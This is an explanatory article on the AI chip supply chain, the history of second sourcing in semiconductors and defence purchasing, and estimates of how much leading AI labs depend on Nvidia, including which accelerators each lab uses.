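# Why AI labs depend on one chip supplier and what a second source would require

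## How AI chips are designed, made and sold

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. AI labs, which develop the largest models, use accelerators by the hundred thousand. Some labs are young firms like OpenAI and Anthropic, and others are divisions of Google and Meta. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, a Californian company that made its name with chips for video games. Nvidia now holds roughly 70% of the AI chip market, according to *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* by Tom's Hardware. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs do the same job. AMD is Nvidia's main rival among firms that sell chips to any buyer.

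None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators. Several other firms work on each chip before it runs a model, and some of them work for both Nvidia and its rivals.

### Training and inference

A model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's text. Nearly all the work is multiplying big grids of numbers and adding up the results. Each multiplication is simple and most do not depend on one another, so a chip with tens of thousands of small cores working in parallel finishes far sooner than a general-purpose processor with fewer, more complex cores.

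Labs use accelerators for two jobs, training models and running them. Training sets the model's weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro with enough memory would need some 400,000 years to do that many. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips that share a training run have to keep exchanging partial results, so the network connecting them matters a great deal, and a lab chooses that network along with the accelerator.

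Inference means running the finished model for users. The weights no longer change. The model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment requires another pass through the weights, which the chip must read from memory every time. A single request occupies few chips compared with a training run, but requests arrive all day from millions of people. The consultancy Deloitte projected that inference would account for two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

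A lab can train its models on one kind of chip and run inference on another. Meta trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's chips but runs inference for Facebook and Instagram on hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which it designs itself. Other labs do not split the work this way. When Anthropic announced an expanded agreement with Amazon, it said it uses over one million Trainium2 chips both to train and to serve its Claude models.

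### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia designs the B300, an accelerator from the generation it calls Blackwell. Its engineers decide what circuits the chip will have and how it will connect to neighbouring chips, and they write the software that goes with it. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, according to its annual report of February 2026. The B300 is a merchant chip, meaning that Nvidia sells it to anyone who will pay and to whom the US government allows it to sell. AMD works the same way.

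Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each design custom accelerators mainly for their own data centres, usually with a partner that helps turn the circuit design into something a factory can make. Broadcom has worked with Google on seven generations of TPU since 2014, and its other customers include Meta and OpenAI. Marvell has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on a chip called Maia. Tom's Hardware puts the two partners' combined share of this design business at roughly 95%, so a company that wants its own accelerator has few partners to choose from. Google built the TPU for its own use, but Anthropic has committed to use up to a million of them through Google's cloud.

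The B300 design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer yields many dies, the separate pieces that do the computing. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest layers. Nvidia lists both Samsung and TSMC among its foundries, but *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) names TSMC as the maker of the logic wafers for the leading AI chips. TSMC also makes the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So although the B300 competes with the TPU and Trainium on price and performance, all three come from the same manufacturer.

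Accelerator dies need memory beside them, and ordinary computer memory is too slow, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked so that many wires can carry data out at once. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double the 141 gigabytes of its earlier H200, and other designers have also been adding memory. Epoch AI estimates that this raised memory's share of the big American designers' spending on chip components from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

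The next step, advanced packaging, joins the dies to the memory. TSMC's main process for this is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine, short wiring that connects them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging was a fairly minor step for older chips, but a lab cannot use a finished B300 die unless there is a place for it on a packaging line. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few firms control each input to AI, finds that one company performs close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current accelerators require.

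After packaging, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron assemble and test the products. Large buyers usually receive racks rather than loose chips. These are cabinets a little over two metres tall with the processors, switches and cabling already installed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, also from the Blackwell generation, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, and Nvidia has now shipped the version for its next generation, Vera Rubin. The processors in one NVL72 draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to run through metal plates on the chips. Amazon and Google also deploy their accelerators as large connected systems, with 144 chips in Amazon's newest Trainium server and up to 9,216 in a single group of Google's TPUs. A lab that changes chip supplier therefore also changes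 the rack and the network, and sometimes the cooling.

The last stage is the data centre, which houses the chips, powers them and removes their heat. Data centres have become very large construction projects. Epoch AI put the cost of building and equipping OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, with construction taking about two years and a few thousand workers.

### Buying, renting and leasing

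Labs get the use of accelerators in three ways, and the choice affects who decides which chips to use.

The simplest way to get AI chips is to buy them. In February 2026, Meta, which runs its own data centres, agreed to buy what it and Nvidia described as millions of chips, reportedly for tens of billions of dollars. Orders often go through a server maker or distributor, but the buyer owns the machines. It can choose any chip on sale, and it bears the loss if a better one appears the next year.

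Many labs instead rent chips in data centres owned by cloud companies, sometimes under contracts that run for years. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Emily Forlini's *Fortune* article *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which is based on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. It has also signed deals with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Renting spares the lab an enormous outlay, but the cloud company buys the hardware, and the lab can choose only from what is installed. Anthropic also warned investors that its three main clouds build AI products of their own and could serve their own needs first when chips are short.

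Renting also makes it harder to measure who depends on whom, because a lab may run its models on a million accelerators without having bought one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the computing power each lab uses separately from what it owns.

In the third approach, which lies between the other two, a partner finds the land and power, builds and runs the site, and leases the lab what it needs there. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. The lab has to own very little under such an arrangement. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the same prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

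Leasing a data centre lets a buyer commit to the building early and to the accelerators later, as Anthropic does. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and the newsletter concludes that a building leased today can take whichever chips arrive when it is ready. That seems right only within limits, because the building must supply the power and liquid cooling that a particular rack needs, and Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Still, a lab that controls the site can put off choosing a chip supplier for longer than a lab that rents a finished cluster, though it takes on a long obligation in return. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre terms run for 20 years and include take-or-pay commitments, which are promises to pay for capacity whether or not the company uses it. Its leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five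 years.

### Why the deals come in gigawatts

Companies used to announce how many chips they were buying, but now they mostly announce capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to a million kilowatts, and the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 on 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators.

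One reason for the change is that electricity determines where a large site can go and how big it can get. Another is that power can be converted into a rough number of chips. If a rack used exactly 100 kilowatts, a gigawatt would supply 10,000 racks, or 720,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The real number is lower because an NVL72 rack draws more than that, but Epoch AI uses the same method to work out the number of servers at a site. Power also gives a common measure for different kinds of chips. A million TPUs and a million Trainium2 chips provide very different amounts of computing, and the number of chips is a poor guide to the size of the building or the bill. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost about $220 billion,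 though a site full of Amazon's own chips might cost a good deal less.

Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of computing capacity. A newer chip usually does more computing per watt, so two one-gigawatt sites can differ greatly in output. Some figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility, including cooling. Announced figures also usually refer to plans. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the largest AI data centre Epoch AI tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November 2026. That is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Broadcom announced in a single agreement.

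### Where the money goes

CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, is the programming platform developers use to write software for Nvidia's GPUs. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent a total of $52 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, counting logic, memory and packaging. Nvidia alone had $57.0 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment, complete racks and gaming cards. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, so production cost roughly $25 of every $100 a customer paid.

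TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers do the physical work, and several other companies design accelerators that train and run leading models. Why does so much of the money go to one designer? And what would a large buyer need before it could use a second source, meaning an independent supplier that can deliver a part for the same job in useful quantity?

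## What counts as a second source

American military buyers used the phrase "second source" for integrated circuits and missile parts, and computer makers adopted it from them in the 1970s.

The definition requires an independent supplier, the same job and a useful quantity, but "the same job" is imprecise. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023), a study of American defence purchasing, allows goods that are "comparable or identical in form and/or function". An identical part fits the existing machine, whereas a comparable one may need a new machine designed around it.

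### Terms that are easy to confuse

A sole source is the only supplier that exists. According to Letts and colleagues, Aerojet Rocketdyne is the sole source of the Javelin missile's rocket motor. In chipmaking, ASML is the sole source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A single source is a supplier the buyer chose when others were available. A buyer with a single source can pay to switch, while a buyer with a sole source has to wait for a new supplier to appear or pay a company to become one.

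One way to use a second source is dual sourcing, which means buying from two suppliers at the same time, usually by splitting each year's order. A buyer can also approve a second supplier and then give it little or no work.

A stockpile of extra accelerators would carry a lab through a few months of shortage, but it is not a second source. The chips come from the same seller at that seller's price, and they lose value as soon as a better chip appears. Two resellers of one product are not a second source either. If two server makers quote for the same Nvidia GPU, they compete only over their own share of the bill, so both quotes go up when Nvidia raises its price.

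### Licensed copies

In the older sense, a second source was a firm that made the identical part, usually with the original designer's permission. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), Jack Carsten, who ran Intel's components group, recalled that nearly all chip sales were military when he entered the business in 1965. The government could have any firm make a patented part, so several firms would bid for the same job. Letts and colleagues write that the military also required its suppliers to develop domestic second sources for functionally identical chips and to share the technical details.

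Buyers wanted a second source because a customer with one supplier could easily run short. Early chips failed often, and neither buyers nor suppliers could forecast demand. Price mattered less, at least to the military, which paid a premium anyway.

Sellers went along with this rather cynically. Carsten said the trick was to persuade a rival to publish a data sheet for your part and then make sure the rival never shipped any. He called such rivals "paper sources".

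The 8085, an early Intel microprocessor, had real second sources. Customers wanted to know that the second supplier was using exactly the same masks, the stencils that print a chip's circuits, so Intel gave its technology to competitors. About a dozen firms around the world made the chip, some with Intel's help and some only under patent licences. Second-sourcing its successor, the 8086, went badly. Mostek, a Texan firm, agreed to make it but switched in late 1980 to a rival Motorola chip, the 68000. Siemens and Fujitsu also signed up but couldn't make it, even with Intel's help, so for a while none of the 8086's nominal second sources was supplying it.

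IBM chose a version of the 8086 for its first personal computer, launched in August 1981, and its purchasing department demanded a second supplier in the United States that could deliver. The witnesses disagree about the timing. Carsten remembered IBM threatening to use the Motorola chip instead. Dave House, who ran the microprocessor business, thought the pressure came only after the PC was selling well, because the small team that designed it worked outside IBM's normal purchasing rules. If House is right, IBM had already committed to the design and got its second supplier because it was buying so many chips.

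Intel turned to AMD, which paid cash and royalties for the 8086 under a 1982 agreement. For later products, the two companies were supposed to swap designs, using a formula that valued each chip by its complexity. Intel lost many sales to its licensees. *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009) reports that Intel captured only 30% of the market for the PC's original processor and 65% for the next generation, the 286. House, who had come to Intel from the minicomputer business, was baffled that companies fought to win a market and then gave the winning design to the losers. The theory was that nervous customers would buy more of a chip if two firms made it, so Intel would hold a smaller share of a much bigger market.

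### Why Intel could keep the 386

Intel introduced the 386 in October 1985 and did not give it to AMD. The chip had cost more than $100 million to develop, twice as much as the 286. Halfhill dates the decision to 1986, but the panel's account suggests that it became firm over several years. Tom Dunlap, Intel's former general counsel, recalled that AMD turned down an offer from Intel in 1985.

Intel's stated reason for refusing was that the exchange of designs with AMD had failed. Ted Jenkins, whose group evaluated what AMD offered, said they wouldn't have put AMD's chips into production even for free. AMD believed it had kept its side of the bargain and took the dispute to arbitration in 1987. All four witnesses worked for Intel, so their view of AMD's designs deserves some skepticism. The quarrel explains why Intel wanted to refuse, but not how it could refuse when big customers had always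 insisted on a second source.

Intel could sell the 386 without a second source partly because IBM, the one customer with enough weight to demand one, wasn't asking. Carsten guessed that IBM had 60 or 70% of the PC business at the time. But IBM was trying to take back control of the PC. Under a 1983 licence, it planned to build its own faster version of the 286 for internal use, and it had no plans for the 386. Compaq, which made PCs compatible with IBM's, could not buy that chip and needed something to compete with it. The computing-history newsletter Abort Retry Fail describes Compaq as not too worried about having a second source. Dozens of smaller firms were also making compatible PCs by then, and every one that bought Intel processors made IBM's demands easier to ignore.

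There was also no equal substitute for the 386. It ran every program written for the 286 and could address far more memory. Other companies sold chips that could address as much memory, but those chips couldn't run the software PC owners had already bought. IBM could plausibly have picked Motorola in 1980, because hardly any PC software existed yet, but five years later switching would have meant starting over with new software.

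Copying the 386 was harder too, because it relied heavily on microcode, a small program built into the processor. In 1986, in a case against the Japanese firm NEC, a court ruled that copyright protects microcode, so a patent licence was no longer enough to make a compatible chip. AMD didn't ship its own version of the 386 until 1991, six years after Intel's, when Intel was already selling the 486.

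Instead of a second source, Intel offered IBM an "internal second source", meaning it would make the 386 in two of its own factories. This protects the buyer if one plant burns down, but it does nothing about the price, since both plants belong to the same seller. House remembered it as a sufficient answer, which shows how little IBM cared at the time. Carsten thought Intel was also lucky in its product. He said the decision could have been a disaster if the 386 had been no more popular than the 286.

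Second sourcing of PC processors continued, as Halfhill points out, but its meaning changed. AMD went from copying Intel's chips to designing its own, and eventually its processors needed a different circuit board from Intel's, although they ran the same programs. By 2009 AMD had about 20% of the market, roughly the share it had held when it copied Intel's chips under license.

Accelerators from different suppliers are even less like copies of each other. Neither AMD's GPU nor Google's TPU will run a kernel compiled for an Nvidia chip. They do the same multiplications, but somebody has to port the software first. The 8085's suppliers made the two parts interchangeable, whereas buyers of accelerators have to do much of that work themselves. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the old meaning of "second source" and the one people now apply to AI chips.

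### A different engine for the same fighter

Jet engines offer a good precedent for the looser meaning. In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney made the only engine, the F100, for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The F100 was powerful, but some stalls forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, and its parts wore out early. Pratt said the engine met its specification and offered to fix the faults if the Air Force paid (Rodriguez 2025, *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*).

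Congress gave the Air Force money for General Electric (GE) to develop an alternative engine from parts of its existing ones. At first the aim was to frighten Pratt, and nobody expected to buy the engine. The tactic worked before GE had sold any of the new engines. In December 1982 Pratt made an unsolicited offer of almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices, with warranties. Drewes (1987) notes in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* that Pratt had refused such terms in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force decided that actual competition might win even better terms than the prospect of it had.

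In 1983 the Air Force asked both firms to bid on about 2,000 engines over six years, with separate prices for winning 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the order. It also required unusual guarantees. The maker had to warrant the engine against defects for three years or 1,000 flight hours, cover the hottest parts for eight years or 3,000 cycles of use, and guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove engines from aircraft. The Air Force also demanded the technical data it needed to buy spare parts elsewhere.

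Pratt's bid for the whole order was competitive, but Pratt priced its warranty to discourage a split. If Pratt lost even one engine, the warranty's price rose to about three times what the Air Force expected the covered repairs to cost. GE's warranty got cheaper as its share got smaller. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt, and came close to giving Pratt nothing.

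In its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that splitting the Air Force's fighter engine order between two companies cost more than giving all of it to either one. GAO still judged the split reasonable because the Air Force was paying for future savings, a more attentive supplier and protection against a stoppage at one firm.

The Air Force then re-ran the contest every year. Rodriguez gives the orders:

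| Fiscal year | GE | Pratt & Whitney | Pratt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 46% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 44% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 55% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 61% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 64% |

Pratt won back the majority by cutting prices and treating its customer better. The 1985 figures make its fall look worse than it was, since Pratt had already received orders for 120 engines for that year without competition. Both firms warranted their new engines to last twice as long as the F100s then in service, and the Air Force expected support costs to drop by about half. Drewes, an Air Force colonel, set out to tell a story his service could be proud of, and in 1987 these improvements were still only expected. But the warranties were contract terms that the Air Force hadn't been able to get while Pratt had a monopoly.

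### Did second sources save money?

The Air Force estimated that the engine competition would save about $3 billion over 20 years. Rodriguez finds it hard to say whether it did, and Pratt later said there was no evidence of any saving. In a 2009 report for Congress, *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, Bolkcom notes that, according to most studies of the contest, the main motive was to make the supplier more responsive, and savings were secondary. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, did find gross savings of 11% compared with Pratt's improved engine and 18% compared with the original.

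Those savings don't include the cost of creating the competition. The Defense Department spent over $376 million developing GE's engine and $600 million making Pratt's more durable so that it could compete. Spread over the 1,564 engines in the table, that is about $620,000 each, nearly a fifth of the price of an engine. The 3,000 or so engines Pratt had delivered before the contest averaged roughly $3.3 million. On purchase price alone, the savings from the first six years probably didn't cover the cost of creating the competition. This estimate is crude because the Air Force would have had to spend something on fixing the F100 anyway, the contest ran until 1994, and much of the benefit came from avoided repairs.

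The same calculation came out worse for the F-35, the next fighter for which Congress wanted two competing engines. By 2007 three official teams had estimated how much competition would need to save to recover the cost of a second engine. GAO estimated 10 to 12%. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated 18% if the two firms also competed for maintenance, and 40%, which it called unrealistic, if they competed only for the sale. The Pentagon's cost analysts estimated nearly 26%. The teams had the same data and disagreed mainly about what to count, such as the cost of running two supply chains. All three expected other benefits, including better fleet readiness, but the Pentagon eventually cancelled the second engine.

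The evidence on missiles is equally mixed. Letts and colleagues cite studies in which second sources cut the lifetime cost of 14 missile programmes by 20%. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), from Virginia Tech, examined the prices paid in four missile programmes and found that dual sourcing had lost money in all of them, partly because splitting an order changes the rate at which each factory produces. GAO's *Cost Effectiveness of Dual Sourcing for Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) reached no conclusion because the agencies had not done the cost-benefit analyses needed. In the theoretical model in Riordan and Sappington's *Second Sourcing* (1989), a second producer is often of limited value.

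A second source seems to save money when it is cheap to create and the order is very large. For the Tomahawk cruise missile, bringing in the second maker cost less than 2% of projected production costs, and the programme reported substantial savings. GE's fighter engine was a modest reworking of existing designs, and *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists this among the reasons for its success. Savings also depend on how the buyer divides the order. When suppliers knew that the loser would still get 40%, some realised they could bid high and earn more on the smaller share.

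Different designs may also compete better than copies. For the Navy's F/A-18 fighter, GE and Pratt both built the same GE engine from the same blueprints, so they could compete only on cost. Analysts cited by Bolkcom say this contest did not achieve what the F-15 and F-16 contest did. A comparison of two cases is weak evidence, but it suggests that the looser kind of second source can have advantages over the strict kind.

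### Four tests

Four tests for a second source follow from this history. Each applies to a particular buyer and job, so the same chip can pass at one lab and fail at another.

A second source's part need not be identical, but it must do the work the buyer would otherwise give to the first supplier's part, at a tolerable cost. An accelerator can qualify for one job and not another, so the job must be specified. Meta's MTIA chip does the same job as an Nvidia GPU when Facebook runs a finished model, but not when Meta trains its most advanced models.

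A second source must be independent of the first, able to set its own price and keep delivering when the first supplier won't. Intel's two factories don't qualify because Intel controls both. Suppliers can also be only partly independent. Nvidia, AMD and Google design rival chips, but all three rely on TSMC to make them.

A second source must ship enough chips for customers to rely on. Mostek, Siemens and Fujitsu all agreed to make the 8086, but they shipped too few for any customer to build a product line on. There's no fixed threshold. If a buyer needs 100,000 accelerators, 2,000 from another supplier are only enough to test. Being able to get 30,000 would give the buyer bargaining power, even though it would still need the first supplier for the rest.

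A part counts as a second source only after the buyer has qualified it, meaning tested it in its own system and accepted it. When the Air Force wanted a second maker of ejection seats for its fighters, it had to pay for the new firm's qualification and for government tests, and it paid higher prices while the firm learned the work, even though the seat was identical. A lab qualifies an accelerator by running its own models on it and checking that the results are right and the speed is acceptable.

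### Five hard cases

An AMD GPU passes the first two tests fairly easily, because AMD sells to anyone, designs its own chips and has a strong incentive to take business from Nvidia. The other two tests depend on the customer. If a lab has already run its own models on AMD's GPUs and accepted the results, the remaining question is how many AMD can deliver. If a lab has written all its kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform, the same GPU is still only a candidate for a second source, however good it is and however many AMD has in stock.

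Google TPUs that a lab can only rent are a less clear case because the lab can't own or move them, but they can still count, since the definition doesn't require ownership. Anthropic has qualified the TPU and contracted for it in bulk, so it has a second source for Nvidia's chips. The weakness is that Google also competes with Anthropic. A lab that moved everything to TPUs would still depend on a single source.

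Renting Nvidia chips from a second cloud gives a lab a second source of computing capacity, but not of chips. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, for example, is for computing on Nvidia GPUs. It protects Anthropic if one of its other clouds fails or raises its rental price, and the software needs relatively little change. But SpaceX has to buy the GPUs from Nvidia, so the deal doesn't give Anthropic an independent source of accelerators. Anthropic's second sources for the chip include the TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

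Whether making one design at two foundries counts as a second source depends on whether a company designs the chip or buys it. If TSMC and Samsung could both make the same accelerator, Nvidia would have a second manufacturer, though its engineers would have to adapt the design to each factory's process. A lab buying that accelerator would be less exposed to trouble at TSMC but just as exposed to Nvidia's pricing. IBM was in the same position as the lab when Intel offered it two factories. Similarly, a second foundry for Google's TPU would give Google another manufacturer, but Anthropic would still be renting the chips from Google.

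A custom chip that exists only on paper fails the last two tests, no matter who has announced it or how many gigawatts the announcement covers, because nobody can qualify it yet and none are available. It may still help a buyer negotiate, as GE's engine did in 1982, when Pratt improved its terms before losing any orders. But Pratt knew that GE already had a working demonstrator, built largely from parts of its earlier engines.

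## How far AI labs depend on Nvidia

Some AI labs have a second source of accelerators and others rely on Nvidia alone, but the commonly quoted figures for Nvidia's share cover the whole market. Estimates in 2026 have ranged from about 70% to about 90%, and much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

The firmest number is Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which the company reported as $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier and 93% of its total revenue. AMD's data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the quarter it reported over the summer, according to *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*, an August Bloomberg News article on Advisor Perspectives. Neither figure covers accelerators alone, since Nvidia's includes networking equipment and AMD's includes ordinary server processors.

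### Why the estimates run from 70% to 90%

The Bloomberg article puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at roughly 90%, while Tom's Hardware put it at roughly 70% in May. I/O Fund, an investment research site, cites unnamed industry researchers who expect Nvidia's share to fall from about 90% in its last two chip generations to about 70% by the end of 2026, as hyperscalers install more of their own chips.

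Some of that decline is probably real, but both numbers can come from a single quarter's shipments. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these units, or 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales. Google's TPUs came to 976,000, AMD's GPUs to 226,000, Amazon's chips to 221,000 and chips from China's Huawei to 132,000.

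But a lab couldn't order a TPU or a Trainium that quarter the way it could order a GPU. Counting only merchant chips, Nvidia's share is 89%, or 93% if the count also leaves out Huawei, which sells almost entirely to Chinese customers. The Bloomberg article doesn't define the market behind its 90% figure, but it gives the figure while discussing AMD, which also sells merchant chips, and counting only merchant chips comes closest to reproducing it.

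Nvidia's share is different again when measured by revenue. Its total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, and about $89 billion of that came from data centres if the proportion was the same as in October. That is 93% of the combined data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD. Broadcom expects to sell $56 billion of AI chips this year, an average of $14 billion a quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said its chip operation would take in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business. Including both companies lowers Nvidia's share to about 77%. This estimate is rough because Amazon's figure is hypothetical and Broadcom's sales were surely not even across the year.

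Nvidia's share of chip revenue overstates its share of computing power, because Google gets its TPUs at closer to cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. It estimates that Google spent $12 to $13 billion on them in 2025, about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of around $200 billion. Yet the TPUs shipped in the last quarter of that year had a third as much computing power as the Nvidia chips shipped in the same quarter. Networking gear and the timing of the TPU ramp-up explain part of the difference, and Nvidia's gross margin probably explains much of the rest.

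Counting chips is the least useful way to measure dependence on Nvidia. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Nvidia at 34% of the data-centre AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, or 678,000 out of about 2 million. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so that share is a poor guide to its share elsewhere. A worldwide count would be hard to produce because most designers don't disclose unit sales, and it would mislead because chips differ in computing power. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but by their specifications they do about as much arithmetic as 360,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs.

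| Measure | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped, China only | First half of 2026 | 34% |
| Computing power shipped, all accelerators | Last quarter of 2025 | 66% |
| Revenue, including Broadcom and Amazon | Mid-2026 | about 77% |
| Computing power shipped, merchant chips only | Last quarter of 2025 | 89% |
| Revenue, Nvidia and AMD only | Mid-2026 | about 93% |

It is harder to tell whether labs' dependence on Nvidia is falling than how large it is now. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more chips than in the second quarter, with twice the total computing power because Google had moved to a more powerful TPU. The shipment was also about twice what Google received in the last quarter of 2025. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled over a similar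 period, so Google may not have gained much ground. In *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, Chen (2026) reported in June that Nvidia was also extending its dominance in inference, where analysts often expect rivals to do best.

The distinction between merchant and custom chips is also becoming less clear. Tunguz, a venture investor, quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying that Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the revenue due in 2027. Amazon plans to start selling its chips outside its own cloud at the end of 2027. By 2028, calculations of Nvidia's share of merchant chips will have to include both companies, and that share will fall even if Google and Amazon make no more chips.

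### How outsiders count a lab's chips

Nearly all public estimates start from financial or electricity data. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI takes reported revenue, splits it among chip models and divides by the price of each. For TPUs, it works from Broadcom's accounts. Its Trainium estimates are the weakest, since Amazon discloses little and the main solid evidence is the size of the data centres that hold the chips. Epoch AI converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents using each chip's specified maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100. A chip with slow memory or unstable software can do much less useful work than this rating implies. The high end of most of Epoch AI's ranges is also about twice the low end.

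OpenAI's computing capacity can be estimated from the power capacity of its data centres, which it disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Including its share of the other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 does 2.5 times as much work. Epoch AI assumed roughly three of the older type of chip for every two of the newer, which gives about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.8 million for the whole fleet. The full model, which allows for rounding and installation delays, gives 1.74 million, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million.

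The two methods agree, which makes the estimate of the fleet's size more credible. Their agreement is not evidence of who designed the chips, because the power calculation assumes that OpenAI's purchases follow Nvidia's sales mix. Evidence about the designers has to come from contracts and from what the companies say about their own systems.

### What each lab runs on

The table shows the labs' approximate chip mixes in early December 2026. Companies seldom publish exact splits, so "mainly" can cover a wide range.

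| Lab | Trains on | Serves users on | Announced or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | More TPU and Trainium; 2 GW of AMD; possibly its own chip |
| Google DeepMind | TPU | TPU | Newer TPUs |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia, some Cerebras | 10 GW with Broadcom, 6 GW of AMD, 2 GW of Trainium |
| Meta | Nvidia for its most advanced models | Its own MTIA for Facebook and Instagram, plus Nvidia | 6 GW of AMD |
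| xAI | Nvidia | Nvidia | More Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia, some AMD and its own Maia | More Maia |

**Anthropic** has the most even mix of chips. It says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its prospectus describes in-house software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, including AMD's GPUs, across several clouds. Forlini reports that the software took years to build. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025, with a range from 35% to 70%. Nvidia GPUs and TPUs made up the rest, in proportions that no outsider has established. The total behind that estimate, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

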